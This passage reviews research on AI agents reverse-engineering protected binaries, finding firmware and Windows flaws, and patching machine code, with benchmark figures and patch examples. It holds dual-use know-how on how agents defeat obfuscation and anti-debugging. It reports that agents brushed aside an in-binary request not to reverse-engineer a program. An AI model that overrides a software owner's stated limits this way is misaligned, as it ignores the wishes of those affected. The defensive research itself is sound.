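Spence and colleagues compared models' scores on protected binaries with their scores on optimised, stripped and statically linked versions of the same programs. With protection, Sol's mean score fell from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6, Fable 5.1's fell from 5.33 to 0.32, and Astra's fell by only 0.10. None of the other five models scored above 0.33 on protected binaries. Protection raised the cost per point to 1.5 times the unprotected level for Astra and 3.4 times for Sol.

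Fable 5.1's collapse may be partly due to the test conditions, so it doesn't prove that obfuscation defeats all but the very best models. Without safeguards or budget limits, Mythos 5.1 fully solved unprotected binaries in 53.9% of attempts and the eight kinds of protected binary in 50.0% to 53.1%. Sol's rate fell from 63.5% to between 43.8% and 50.0%, a much smaller drop than in the public test. The comparison is rough because the models and harnesses differ and the public test's unprotected baseline contains only 16 binaries, but it suggests that obfuscation often works by using up an agent's time and budget, which a determined attacker can extend.

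Some test versions displayed a request that AI agents not reverse-engineer the program. Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed it in a single step of reasoning. In one version, the code that displayed the request helped an agent find the protected part of the program.

### Where agents get stuck

*Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, presented by Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues at a workshop in February 2026, uses logs of failed attempts to examine which protections stop agents and why. The study tested three agents from December 2025: Claude Code with Opus 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro. The 24 tasks came from hacking contests held in 2025. In each task, the agent had up to three attempts to find the secret text that a small program would accept. Claude Code solved 15 tasks, Codex 14 and ChatGPT 19. Three tasks were not solved by any agent.

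Protections that hide code or block debugging often failed to stop the agents. When a program was packed, they let it unpack itself and copied the code from memory. If a program quit when it detected a debugger, they patched out the check. Such obstacles mainly made the runs longer, which caused agents to lose track of earlier evidence. In one task, though, no agent found a workable way to debug the program, and all failed.

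On complicated code, agents tended to use standard methods even when those methods didn't suit the program. One such method, symbolic execution, treats the input as an unknown and works out the conditions that lead down each path through the code. Some agents kept trying it on programs with so many paths that it could run almost indefinitely.

False clues also misled the agents. One program used the cipher XTEA but contained constants reminiscent of other ciphers, and in several runs the agent identified the wrong cipher. In another program, the decompiler output suggested that a decoy function checked the input, though the program never ran it. Several agents analysed the decoy in detail and gave a wrong answer. Agents that accepted a false clue tended to explain away the evidence against it.

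Removing the decompiler made little difference. Claude Code solved 17 tasks without it and 15 with it, while Codex solved 14 either way. With so few attempts, the extra two could be luck, but the logs show one way a decompiler can be a disadvantage. One program did its calculations through C++ exception handlers, the code that normally deals with errors. The decompiled version hid details of registers and the stack that Claude Code needed, and Claude Code succeeded only when it had to read the machine instructions. These programs were small, and an agent probably needs the decompiler more in a large one, if only to navigate it.

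Agents and people sometimes struggled with different tasks. All the agents solved a task that only 2.1% of contest teams had solved, apparently because they recognised a well-known type of pipe puzzle in the code. They did worse with a modified version of WebAssembly, a standard instruction format used mainly in web browsers. The task's author had changed which number stands for which instruction. Some human teams found the change by comparing the program with the public source code it was based on, but the agents kept assuming the standard numbering.

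Nishizaka and colleagues recommend that developers who want to keep agents out use protections that repeatedly make an agent's observations fail, and deliberately depart from standards so that the agent's knowledge from training misleads it. They see less value in measures that only confuse decompilers. They did not build and test such protections, and newer models may be harder to stop. Several of SRE-Bench's protected versions withhold keys or parts of the loader's logic until a server supplies them, and Astra averaged between 5.56 and 6.00 on those versions.

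Agents also tend to settle on something familiar when they analyze encryption code. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 432 small programs that combine 48 encryption algorithms with three ways of storing the key and three levels of difficulty. The agent had to name the algorithm, find the key, rewrite the encryption in Python and recover the input that the program accepts. GPT-5.4 did best. Counting the best of three attempts, it averaged 64 points out of 100 and recovered the input in 59% of cases. When models couldn't identify an algorithm, they often named a famous one. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly answered AES, the most widely used cipher, 306 times.

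Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of hiding constants, the fixed tables of numbers that identify many ciphers. A conventional tool that searches for known constants recognised 20 of the 48 algorithms when the constants were visible and one when they were hidden. Hiding them also lowered the models' scores, especially for naming the algorithm. Unlike in SRE-Bench, the models also lost points when the code was compiled with optimisation. The two results may be consistent, since most of the CREBench models are older and SRE-Bench's weaker models also lost points on optimised code. CREBench also stopped an agent after 30 rounds.

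CREBench, unlike SRE-Bench, compares agents with people. Three experts averaged 92 points on 48 programs from the hardest level, with up to two hours for each and no help from language models. GPT-5.4's average of 64 includes the easier levels, so on the same programs it was probably more than 28 points behind. But GPT-5.4 is older than the models that did best on SRE-Bench, and its result depended on the harness. On some of the hardest programs, with one attempt each, it averaged 33 points in CREBench's own harness and 45 in Codex.

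### People working with language models

In practice, a person often reads the model's output and decides whether to believe it. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works. They surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering, then watched 48 of them, half novices and half experts, analyse two programs. Each program had 26 functions and more than 400 lines of code. One was a server with its own encrypted protocol, and the other was an encrypted file manager. Both contained weaknesses that let a user read a protected file.

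Participants worked in IDA Pro, and each had access to a language model for one of the two programs, chosen at random. With a click they could have the model summarise a function, identify a known algorithm, suggest names, explain a library function or look for vulnerabilities. They could also ask questions in a chat window. Afterwards they explained in writing how to get at the protected file, and two researchers marked each explanation out of 8. The understanding rate was this score divided by the time taken, in points per minute.

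Novices benefited most from using a model. Their average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07, an increase of about 98% before rounding, and no longer differed significantly from the experts' rate. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives the novices' rate without a model as 0.06, apparently for the same measurements, which would make the improvement much smaller. Experts' rates hardly changed. With a model, they were about 2.4 times as fast on four functions that implement standard algorithms, such as Base64, which represents data as text. But they were much slower on two functions with custom logic, and the two effects seem to have cancelled out.

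The models were also better at naming standard algorithms than other code. On the 13 functions that implement these algorithms, 85% of the models' names were right, compared with 66% of the names people chose. On the other 37 functions, the models got 57% right and people 65%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone looking for a flaw usually cares most about the custom code, where the models showed no advantage over people.

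With a model, participants added more names, types and comments to the program, with the average rising from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. But only the additions people made themselves correlated with better understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to decide what a function does, and that accepting a generated name skips this step. Alternatively, people who already understood the program may have had more to add. The useful approach seemed to be reading the model's summary of a function and then naming the function oneself.

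The most successful participants consulted the model early and sparingly. Nine of the top ten asked all their questions about a function the first time they opened it, and they averaged 1.71 queries per function, compared with 3.43 for the bottom ten. They also used the model less on long functions. People who are stuck naturally ask more questions, so this doesn't prove that asking fewer helps. One expert wouldn't give novices such a tool, fearing they would "reverse a lot of programs without actually understanding what's going on".

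The study, run in 2024 and 2025, used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far weaker than those in SRE-Bench. The models couldn't run tools on their own, and the participants weren't allowed to run the programs or use a debugger. A current agent could check some of its own claims, so the study's figures for speed and accuracy are probably out of date. Confident answers may still be hard to judge, since even Astra gave wrong answers on binaries that it could solve.

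Wrong answers did the most damage when participants asked the model to look for vulnerabilities. Three people reported a nonexistent buffer overflow in the server program, each in a different function that the model had suggested. They spent at least 231% more time than average on those functions. Across all participants, those who used the vulnerability feature more often tended to understand the program less.

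## Finding the flaw to be fixed

Before patching a binary, someone has to find the faulty instructions and work out what they should do instead. This is easier if the flaw is already public. For instance, if a router contains an old copy of an open-source library with a published flaw, an agent only has to recognise code that somebody else has described. If nobody has reported the flaw, the agent has to discover it and show that it is real.

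### Known flaws in bundled libraries

The quickest check is to search the binary for version strings, short pieces of text such as "OpenSSL 1.0.1f" that many libraries contain. An agent can then look up each version in a public list of vulnerabilities. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this task with FIRMHIVE, a system of cooperating agents that analyses firmware, the software built into devices such as routers. FIRMHIVE reported an average of 28.5 findings about bundled components per device, compared with 5.6 for a single agent with the same tools and model.

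A version string can mislead, though, so the agent has to look at the code to confirm whether the flaw is present. Maintainers often copy a security fix into an old version without changing its number, so a library that looks vulnerable may be safe. A vendor may also have built the library without the vulnerable feature. A program without the library's version string may still contain the flaw, because a developer may have copied in a few of the library's source files, including the flawed code but not the file that contains the string.

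A different compiler, optimisation setting or processor changes most of a program's bytes, so comparing them with those of a known vulnerable copy rarely works. Matching tools instead compare features more likely to survive, such as constants, the library functions the code calls, and the pattern of jumps between blocks of instructions. Researchers have worked on matching code across processors since at least 2016, when Eschweiler, Yakdan and Gerhards-Padilla published the discovRE method.

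Many newer methods use a neural network to turn each function into a vector, a list of numbers. In training, the network receives pairs of functions compiled from the same source in different ways, and learns to give them vectors that point in nearly the same direction. The similarity of two vectors a and b is then:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| is the length of a. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a result near 0 means the functions are probably unrelated. To look for a known flaw, the analyst compiles the vulnerable library function, computes its vector and ranks the functions in the binary by similarity to it.

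A high score suggests that the library function is present, but it doesn't show whether the vendor has fixed it. Many fixes add only a length check, so the vulnerable and fixed versions have almost the same vector. The analyst or agent still has to read the best match and look for the check.

Sometimes there is a written description of a flaw but no source code to compile. *Cross-modal Retrieval Models for Stripped Binary Analysis* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2025) presents BinSeek, a search tool trained to find functions in stripped binaries from plain-language descriptions. It has to pick out the relevant functions from thousands of candidates without their original names.

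### Telling security fixes from other changes

A vendor's update can also reveal where a flaw is. Comparing the old and new binaries shows which functions changed, but most changes in a typical update are unrelated to security, and vendors often don't say which ones are. Someone who can't install the whole update, perhaps because it breaks other equipment, would want to find and apply only the security fix.

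In *Empirical Study of Code Large Language Models for Binary Security Patch Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can pick out security fixes. They took patches from five open-source projects, including Linux and PHP, and compiled the affected files before and after each patch at several optimisation levels. This gave 19,448 pairs, of which 8,311 were security fixes. For each pair, a model saw the change either as assembly (a disassembler's output) or as decompiled code, and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it was a security fix.

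The researchers tested 19 small code models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and two larger general models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-R1. Without extra training, none got more than 52.3% right, while answering "no" every time would have scored about 57%. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 71% of the ordinary changes as security fixes when it read decompiled code. Many of the small models continued writing code instead of answering the question.

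Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, helped a great deal:

| Training data | Best accuracy | False alarms in that model |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 72.0% | 20.7% |
| Decompiled code | 91.5% | 5.8% |
| Decompiled code plus 23,222 source-code patches | 93.3% | 3.7% |

The false-alarm column gives the share of ordinary changes that the model wrongly labeled as security fixes. All 19 models did better with decompiled code than with assembly, by 17 percentage points on average. One patch in the study, which enlarges a buffer in a Linux graphics driver from 4,096 to 65,536 bytes, shows why. In the decompiled code, the new number appears inside a call to `amdgpu_ih_ring_init`, so the reader can see what it is for. In assembly, a different constant is loaded into the register `esi`, and the call comes several instructions later. Li and colleagues also found that decompiled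 code resembles source code, which makes up most of these models' training data, much more closely than assembly does.

*Enhancing Reverse Engineering* (2024) found that the models of that time classified flaws less accurately in decompiled code than in source code.

The accuracy of 93.3% would probably be lower in practice. In the study, 43% of the changes were security fixes, far more than in most updates. If an update changed 1,000 functions and 20 of the changes were security fixes, the best model would find about 18 of them and raise about 36 false alarms at the study's error rates, so only a third of the functions it flagged would contain security fixes. The test files also appear to have kept their function names, judging by the driver example, whereas vendors usually strip theirs. On the other hand, the models were small, had no tools and gave one-word answers, so the results are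 weak evidence of what a current agent can do. Agents have since used such comparisons to reconstruct the flaws themselves, for Linux packages in *Patch2Vuln* (2026) and for a Windows program in Netskope's *When Mythos Owns The Loop*.

### Unknown flaws in firmware

A router's firmware may contain thousands of files, and one flaw can involve several of them. For example, a web page might pass a user's text to a script, which passes it to a program that runs it as a command. To find such a flaw, an agent has to trace the text through each file, and a single agent tends to lose track of where the text came from.

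Zhang and colleagues' FIRMHIVE divides the work among a tree of agents. The first agent receives the firmware and the user's request. Directory agents look through folders and choose what to inspect, file agents examine one file each, and function agents follow untrusted data through compiled code from one function to the next. Any agent can start others and give each of them one object and one question. Each new agent starts with an empty context window and returns a short answer with evidence, such as an address and a few lines of code. File agents also save their findings in a shared store, so one can connect an overflow in a library with a program elsewhere that passes outside input to that library.

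The researchers ran FIRMHIVE with DeepSeek-V3.1 on 49 firmware images from Netgear, D-Link, TP-Link and Tenda, which contained about 64,000 files. It reported 1,802 flaws, 404 of them outside binaries, for instance in web pages. The researchers checked a random 200 of these by hand, confirming 142 (71%) and finding 42 false alarms. The paper doesn't account for the other 16. If the sample is typical, about 1,280 of the reported flaws are real. Of 100 candidates that FIRMHIVE had rejected, 26 also turned out to be real. The researchers counted a flaw as real even if an attacker would first need a valid login to the device, so not all of these are urgent.

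Mango, a conventional analysis tool, reported 1,109 flaws in the same firmware, and just under half were real. FIRMHIVE reported 37 flaws per image, while a single agent with the same tools and model reported about one. But FIRMHIVE used 17.4 million tokens per image, roughly 80 times as many as the single agent, and typically started about 250 agents.

Some of the same researchers later built FORGE, which assigns agents in a similar way but concentrates on individual binaries. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Feedback-Driven Execution for LLM-Based Binary Analysis*, ran it on 3,457 binaries from the same four vendors. It reported 1,274 flaws, and the researchers estimate from a sample that 72.3% are real. The rate was about 81% for command injections, in which a program runs an attacker's text as a command, but only 59% for buffer overflows. This is likely because an agent can confirm a command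 injection mainly by showing that the text arrives unfiltered, while for an overflow it also has to get the buffer's size and every length calculation right.

In a smaller test on 500 binaries, a single agent found an average of 1.3 confirmed flaws per run. A version that started helpers one at a time found 22, and the full system, with helpers working in parallel, found 136. But these results come from DeepSeek-V3, and newer models can keep track of much longer tasks.

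### Unknown flaws in commercial programs

*Towards Generality* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), a USENIX Security paper, presents BINREX, which helps an agent find the right functions in a stripped binary before analysing them in detail. BINREX first adds information about what each function probably does, so that the agent can find the relevant code from a request in ordinary language. A planner then splits the request into smaller tasks. For each task, BINREX writes an IDA Pro script, runs it, checks the output and corrects the script if necessary, all without running the binary.

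BINREX solved 83.3% of 72 automatically checkable tasks on commercial software, compared with 27.8% for Codex alone and 43.1% for Codex with IDA Pro. BINREX also cut the total analysis time from 87.9 hours to 36.1. The tasks cover binary analysis in general, so 83.3% isn't the share of flaws it would find. But the comparison suggests that a coding agent can waste much of its effort looking in the wrong places even with a good disassembler.

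The most detailed evidence on finding flaws in closed-source programs comes from *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026), which built a single agent, SLYP, and tested it on 20 components of Windows services. These services run with more privileges than ordinary programs but accept requests from them, so a flaw can let an attacker take over more of the machine. The tests covered race conditions, which are errors that occur when two operations on the same data overlap in time. Of the 379 functions that outside programs could call, 64 were vulnerable.

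| Agent and model | Vulnerable functions found (of 64) | False alarms | Flaws proved by a crash (of 40 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLYP, GPT-5.4 | 64 | 2 | 23 |
| SLYP, Opus 4.6 | 64 | 4 | 27 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 49 | 17 | 0 |

The agents' scores for finding functions are somewhat inflated. They use the best of three runs for each component, and the list of 64 includes only flaws that at least one of the agents or an outside researcher had found, so flaws that everyone missed don't count. The agents could also see function names, because Microsoft publishes them for Windows. Even so, a conventional tool for detecting these races, at its best setting, found only 35 of the 64 and raised 216 false alarms.

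The zeros in the last column are mostly due to missing tools. To prove a flaw, an agent had to write a program that crashed the service, and the basic versions of Codex and Claude Code couldn't compile and run one on the test machine. With all of SLYP's tools, Codex proved 22 cases and Claude Code proved 26. Ordinary coding agents can therefore do this work, but someone has to set up a test machine with a debugger first. In total, Lee and colleagues reported 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows to Microsoft, which paid them $203,000 in rewards.

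AI companies report similar abilities but publish fewer figures for closed-source programs. Anthropic describes using Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, to find flaws in closed-source software. According to Penligent, a security company, the model first reconstructs plausible source code from the stripped binary. It then searches for flaws using both the reconstruction and the original binary, so it can check a suspected flaw against the real instructions. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, reports that the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws, though the total doesn't show how many came from binaries alone. It also reports that checking, reporting and patching the flaws had become slower than finding them.

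Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that outsiders can't judge such examples without knowing how many false alarms the model raised. It also predicts that models will do worse on software unlike their training data, such as medical device firmware. Results from SRE-Bench weaken this objection, since the best models understood private programs they couldn't have seen. But understanding a program is only part of finding its flaws, and the owners of unusual old equipment are among those who most need to patch without source code.

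### Why the crash is often not the cause

A crash gives the defender an address, but the instruction at that address may be correct. In the Equation Editor exploit, the faulty copy took effect only when the function finished. A program that overruns a heap buffer may run normally for minutes and then crash in an unrelated function that uses the damaged data.

One of the Windows flaws that Lee and colleagues describe, in a service for printing, shows how far apart the two can be. In simplified form, the function `SetPrintTicket` does this:

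```c
old = this->buffer;
if (old) free(old);
fresh = malloc(size);
this->buffer = fresh;
memcpy(fresh, data, size);
```

The code releases the old buffer, reserves a new one, stores the new address and copies the data in. This works if only one request runs at a time. If a second request arrives just after the first has stored the new address, the second reads that address as `old` and releases the buffer. The first then copies its data into memory that the program no longer owns, and with the right debugging settings, the program crashes at `memcpy`. With slightly different timing, both requests read the same old address and each releases the buffer, so the program crashes at `free`.

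The cause in both cases is the lack of a lock to make the second request wait until the first has finished. An agent that looked only at the crash might add a check that `fresh` isn't zero before the copy. This wouldn't help, because releasing a buffer doesn't change the address stored in `fresh`. Even a lock in `SetPrintTicket` isn't enough if another function uses the same buffer without taking the lock, so some of these flaws need changes in several functions.

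An analyst finds the cause by working backwards from the crash, asking where the bad value came from and which earlier instruction should have prevented it. KernelRCA, a tool by Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), automates much of this for the Linux kernel. It records the instructions that contributed to a crash, the function calls that led to them and the data that passed between them. It diagnosed 54 memory errors, and in a user study its reports helped people understand and fix them.

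### What a defender needs to know

Suppose a router crashes when someone sends it a long device name, and an agent traces the crash to a function that copies the name into a 64-byte buffer. The patch should limit the name to 63 characters, because text in C ends with a zero byte and a limit of 64 would leave a one-byte overflow. The decompiled code may also show the wrong buffer size, so the agent should check the size in the machine instructions.

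The defender also has to decide whether the function should cut off names that are too long or reject them. If it rejects them, it has to release any memory or lock it has taken, then return a value that its callers treat as an error. Otherwise the patch might fix the overflow but make the router freeze.

The same mistake may occur elsewhere, for example in a second function that reads the name from a settings file. The Linux kernel flaw Copy-Fail went unnoticed for years, but its discovery quickly led to that of a similar flaw, Dirty-Frag. An agent can look for repeats by using cross-references to list every function that writes to the buffer, or by searching the binary for similar code.

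Finally, the defender needs the exact version of the file that the router runs, since addresses differ between versions. The defender also needs an input that reliably triggers the crash. It is just as useful to have a few ordinary names that the patched router should still accept, including one of exactly 63 characters.

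## Changing the machine code directly

A defender who knows which instructions are wrong and what they should do must then change the bytes in the file. Three methods for doing this predate language models. A small fix can replace instructions with others of the same length. A larger fix needs new code elsewhere in the file and a jump to reach it. A tool can also turn the whole program into editable assembly, which lets the defender insert instructions anywhere and then rebuild the program.

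### Overwriting instructions in place

Suppose a program checks the length of some data before copying it into a 64-byte buffer. The check consists of two instructions, shown here in Intel's notation:

| Address | Original bytes | Original instruction | Patched bytes | Patched instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0x401136 | 83 F8 40 | `cmp eax, 64` | 83 F8 40 | `cmp eax, 64` |
| 0x401139 | 7E 0A | `jle 0x401145` | 76 0A | `jbe 0x401145` |

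The register `eax` holds the length, and `cmp` compares it with 64, which is 40 in hexadecimal. If the length is 64 or less, `jle` ("jump if less or equal") skips the next ten bytes, which handle the error, and goes straight to the copy at 0x401145.

The flaw is that `jle` treats the numbers as signed. A length of −1, which the processor stores as FFFFFFFF, is less than 64 and passes the check. But copying functions such as `memcpy` treat lengths as unsigned, so they would try to copy billions of bytes into the buffer. Changing the byte 7E to 76 turns `jle` into `jbe` ("jump if below or equal"), which treats the numbers as unsigned. FFFFFFFF then means 4,294,967,295, and the program rejects it. Lengths from 0 to 64 still pass, and nothing in the file has moved.

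Before making this edit, the defender should check that no caller uses a negative length on purpose, for instance −1 to mean "no data".

An in-place edit can also remove code. On x86 processors, the do-nothing instruction `NOP` is a single byte, 90, so a row of them can replace an instruction of any length. *Editing binaries* demonstrates this on its small example program, which prints either "got an arg" or "no args". Replacing both of the program's jumps with `NOP`s makes it print both messages, because the processor no longer skips either branch. The essay also warns beginners against trying their first binary edit in an emergency. An update that breaks the updater leaves no easy way to send a correction.

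The main constraint is space. In the example, the instruction `83 F8 40` stores the 64 as a signed byte, which can hold at most 127. Raising the limit to 200 for a 200-byte buffer would require a five-byte instruction, which would overwrite the `jle` that follows. On 64-bit ARM processors, every instruction is four bytes long, so a replacement instruction always fits, but an additional one still needs room.

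### Adding code with a detour

Suppose the program must also reject a length of zero. The two existing instructions leave no room for another check, so the patch puts the new code at 0x405000 and overwrites the old check with a jump to it:

| Address | Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x401136 | E9 C5 3E 00 00 | `jmp 0x405000` | Goes to the new code |
| 0x405000 | 85 C0 | `test eax, eax` | Checks whether the length is zero |
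| 0x405002 | 0F 84 33 C1 FF FF | `je 0x40113B` | If it is, goes to the error handling |
| 0x405008 | 83 F8 40 | `cmp eax, 64` | Compares the length with 64 |
| 0x40500B | 0F 86 34 C1 FF FF | `jbe 0x401145` | If it is acceptable, goes to the copy |
| 0x405011 | E9 25 C1 FF FF | `jmp 0x40113B` | Otherwise, goes to the error handling |

An x86 jump stores the distance to its target, counted from the end of the jump. The first jump starts at 0x401136 and is five bytes long, so it ends at 0x40113B. The distance is 0x405000 − 0x40113B = 0x3EC5. The byte E9 means "jump", and the distance follows with its lowest byte first, which gives E9 C5 3E 00 00.

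This jump overwrites both instructions of the old check, so the new code has to perform them instead. The comparison contains no address, so the patch can copy it unchanged. The conditional jump can't be copied as it is, because its 0A means "ten bytes ahead" and would now point to the wrong place. Its short form reaches at most 127 bytes forward or 128 back, so the patch uses a six-byte form with a new distance. Calls, and instructions that find data by its distance from the code, also need new distances when they are moved.

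Here the two old instructions happen to take up exactly five bytes. More often the jump would end in the middle of an instruction. The patch then has to move that whole instruction to the new code and fill the leftover bytes with `NOP`s.

A detour fails if other code jumps into the middle of the overwritten bytes. If a loop elsewhere in the function jumped to the old `jle` at 0x401139, the processor would now execute the last two bytes of the new jump, 00 00, as an instruction that changes a byte in memory, and the program would probably crash. Cross-references reveal many such jumps but can miss those whose target the program calculates as it runs. The new code must also leave the registers with the values that the rest of the function needs.

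Some binaries have a run of unused bytes, known as a code cave, long enough to hold the new code. Otherwise, the patch has to enlarge the file and change its header so that the operating system loads the added part as executable code. A small controller may have no spare memory for the added code.

### Rebuilding the whole program

Detours are awkward when a fix changes code in many places. A tool can instead lift the whole program to assembly text, replacing addresses with names. `jle 0x401145` then becomes something like `jle copy_data`, with the label `copy_data` marking the jump's target. The defender can insert as many instructions as the fix needs, and the assembler works out the new distances when it rebuilds the program.

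The difficulty is knowing which numbers are addresses. The value 0x401145 in the program's data could be the address of the copying code, stored for a later jump, or the ordinary number 4,198,725. If the tool mistakes an address for a number, the program will jump to where the code used to be. If it makes the opposite mistake, rebuilding may change an ordinary number without warning.

*Match & Mend* (Jänich, Sievers and Kinder, 2026) compares eleven earlier tools for rewriting binaries. Some handle only position-independent programs, which the operating system can load at any address. These programs list the places where addresses need adjusting, so RetroWrite (for 64-bit x86) and Armore (for 64-bit ARM) don't have to guess where they are. MultiVerse instead keeps a table that translates old addresses into new ones. E9Patch adds detours and leaves other instructions where they are, so their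 addresses don't change. Most of the eleven tools were built to add monitoring or testing code, so a person still has to work out the repair and write it.

Other tools lift a program to a compiler's intermediate language, from which the compiler can generate new machine code. Egalito does this for 64-bit programs, and Bratus lists Remill and Anvill, which translate binaries into the intermediate language of the LLVM compiler framework. Intermediate code is easier to transform automatically than assembly, but the extra translation can introduce errors. Recompiling only one function limits how much of the program these errors can affect.

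A rebuilt program can differ from the original almost everywhere, even when it is rebuilt from source, which makes it harder to show that only the faulty behaviour changed. *Minimal Binary Patching for Safety-Critical Systems* (Awadhutkar, Tamrawi and Sauceda, 2026) describes one source change that altered thousands of bytes after recompilation, whereas the paper's binary-rewriting method changed only a few. The experiment was preliminary, but it shows why car and aircraft makers, who have to certify their software, are interested in small binary patches.

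### Automatic patching before language models

In August 2016, seven computer systems competed in the final of DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* to find, exploit and patch flaws in binaries without human help.

An easy way to make a program secure is to replace it with one that does nothing. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) explains how the qualifying round's scoring ruled this out. A system earned points for each flaw it patched, and its points for a program doubled if it also found an input that crashed the original. It lost points if the patched program ran more slowly or no longer did everything the original did.

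Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the final (DARPA, 2016). It could place a detour before suspicious code to run instructions that prevented a crash, or rebuild the program with its own recompilation software. But it did nothing for about the last 30 of the 96 rounds because it received data too late. In *The Only Winning Move*, fuzyll (2016) asks whether doing nothing was the best strategy. The contest showed that machines could do the whole job, from finding a flaw to installing a patch, on programs written for a simplified operating system. Ordinary commercial software is harder to analyse and usually has no automatic referee.

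Some of the contest's software remained in use afterwards. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes the team's entry, Mechanical Phish. The team also wrote Patcherex, which inserts patches into binaries and works with angr, a free framework for analysing them. Patcherex and angr later became part of Assured Micropatching, DARPA's programme for equipment whose source code or build process is lost.

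That programme had a budget of $50 million, according to the University of Michigan's *$1.8M DARPA project aims to protect cars, trucks and spacecraft from hackers* (2020). Each part of the work had its own tools. For example, OFRAK unpacks, modifies and repacks firmware, while PATE compares a program's behaviour before and after a patch. DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* lists eleven such tools.

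Colorado State University, with help from the engine maker Cummins, tested the tools on heavy vehicles, using equipment that included a Cummins CM2350 engine controller. The university's *Systems engineering researchers receive DARPA grant to evaluate micropatching for improved cybersecurity* describes three phases, ending with networked, truck-like systems. According to Bratus, the software grew from between 1,000 and 10,000 lines of source code on development boards to about five million lines in the largest systems. One tool, MRAM, lets an engineer edit a C-like version of the code and turns the edit into a machine-code patch. On the programme's test problems, its patches changed an average of four instructions. Purdue University and EPFL demonstrated another tool on firmware for the ArduPilot drone autopilot.

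*Assured Micropatching Hackathon* (Shortridge, 2023) reports that researchers at a Colorado State laboratory used a micropatch in 2023 to stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in an engine's software. That November, students and engineers with little prior knowledge of the systems or of binary patching gathered at Cummins' headquarters to patch simulated flaws in NASA rovers, satellites and engine controllers. Assured Information Security's *DARPA Researchers, Students and Industry Partners Demonstrate Micropatching to Secure Legacy Software* quotes a member of a team that produced 16 patches in two days. At least some of these patches seem to have been alternative fixes for one bug, which made the rovers miscalculate temperatures.

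The US Army also took part, with a light off-road vehicle called the Polaris MRZR. In *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) write that even attackers who had broken into the vehicle's systems couldn't make it do anything its operator hadn't approved. They credit formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software, but don't say how much micropatches contributed.

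These accounts show micropatches working on real vehicle controllers, including some made by people new to the work. But they come from organisations that ran or joined the programme, and none reports how many attempts failed.

### Moving a published fix into old firmware

The failures of Match & Mend, a tool that Jänich and colleagues built, are more fully documented. The tool repairs old copies of open-source libraries in firmware for 32-bit ARM processors, which are common in routers and cameras. It doesn't require help from the device's maker, and it doesn't use a language model.

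The researchers illustrate the method with an invented flaw in libpng, a library for reading images. The old version rejects an index (a position in a list) of zero but accepts negative ones, so the program can write outside the list. The new version accepts only positive indexes and sets a safe value when the check fails.

Match & Mend needs the vulnerable library from the device, a fixed version that the user compiles from public source code, and the name of the affected function. It finds the function in both files by name or, if the library is stripped, by similarity. It then divides both versions of the function into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that the processor always enters at the start and leaves at the end. Two blocks match if their instructions are the same apart from addresses. The patch extends from the first unmatched block to the last unmatched block, including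 any matching blocks in between. If no blocks match, the tool transfers the whole function.

The tool copies these blocks into space added to the old library and overwrites the start of the faulty code with a jump to them. It then points each call and jump in the copy to the corresponding place in the old library. If the fix uses a function or an error message that the old library lacks, the tool copies that as well.

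References to data take more work. ARM code often finds a piece of text by adding a stored number to the address of the current instruction. In one of the paper's examples, the instruction that does the addition moves to 0x130C, and the text it needs is at 0x2500 in the old library. In this mode the processor counts from four bytes past the instruction, so the stored number x has to satisfy:

x + 0x130C + 4 = 0x2500

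The correct value is 0x11F0. The paper gives 0x14F0, which would be right only if the instruction had stayed at its old address, 0x100C. The error is in the paper's explanation and isn't evidence about the software, but a patch that used 0x14F0 would point 0x300 bytes past the text.

Instruction lengths can change too. Much 32-bit ARM code uses Thumb, a compact format whose instructions are two or four bytes long. A two-byte jump may need four bytes once its target is farther away, which shifts the instructions after it. Match & Mend tracks these shifts and corrects the affected distances.

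Jänich and colleagues first tested the tool on 14 known flaws in the libraries libpng, LibTIFF, LibXML2 and OpenSSL. They compiled each vulnerable library at three optimisation levels, making 42 cases, but always compiled the fix at the middle level. A patch counted as successful if an input that had triggered the flaw no longer did so and the library still passed its usual tests.

Match & Mend succeeded in 32 of the 42 cases, or 76%. Four failures came from wrong matches between the old and new code. The other six involved two LibTIFF flaws, where the tool couldn't follow data that the function stored on the stack. The test included only flaws confined to a single function, so fixes that span several functions could be harder.

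The second test used firmware from Netgear, TP-Link, D-Link and Tenda:

| Library | Flaws | Cases | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | 3 | 90 | 90 |
| libflac | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| libpng | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| libpcap | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The tool patched 126 of 131 cases (96%), and every patched library passed its tests. In the other five, angr failed to recover the library's control flow. The total depends heavily on zlib, because just three zlib flaws account for more than two thirds of the cases. The flaws were also chosen partly because the libraries were easy to compile.

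A second weakness is that the firmware test had no inputs that triggered the flaws. The researchers ran the tests in emulation and wrote their own for the affected function when they couldn't use a library's existing tests. The results show that Match & Mend inserted the new code and that the libraries still worked, but not that the flaws were gone. The 76% is therefore better evidence of successful repair, although the 96% comes from real firmware.

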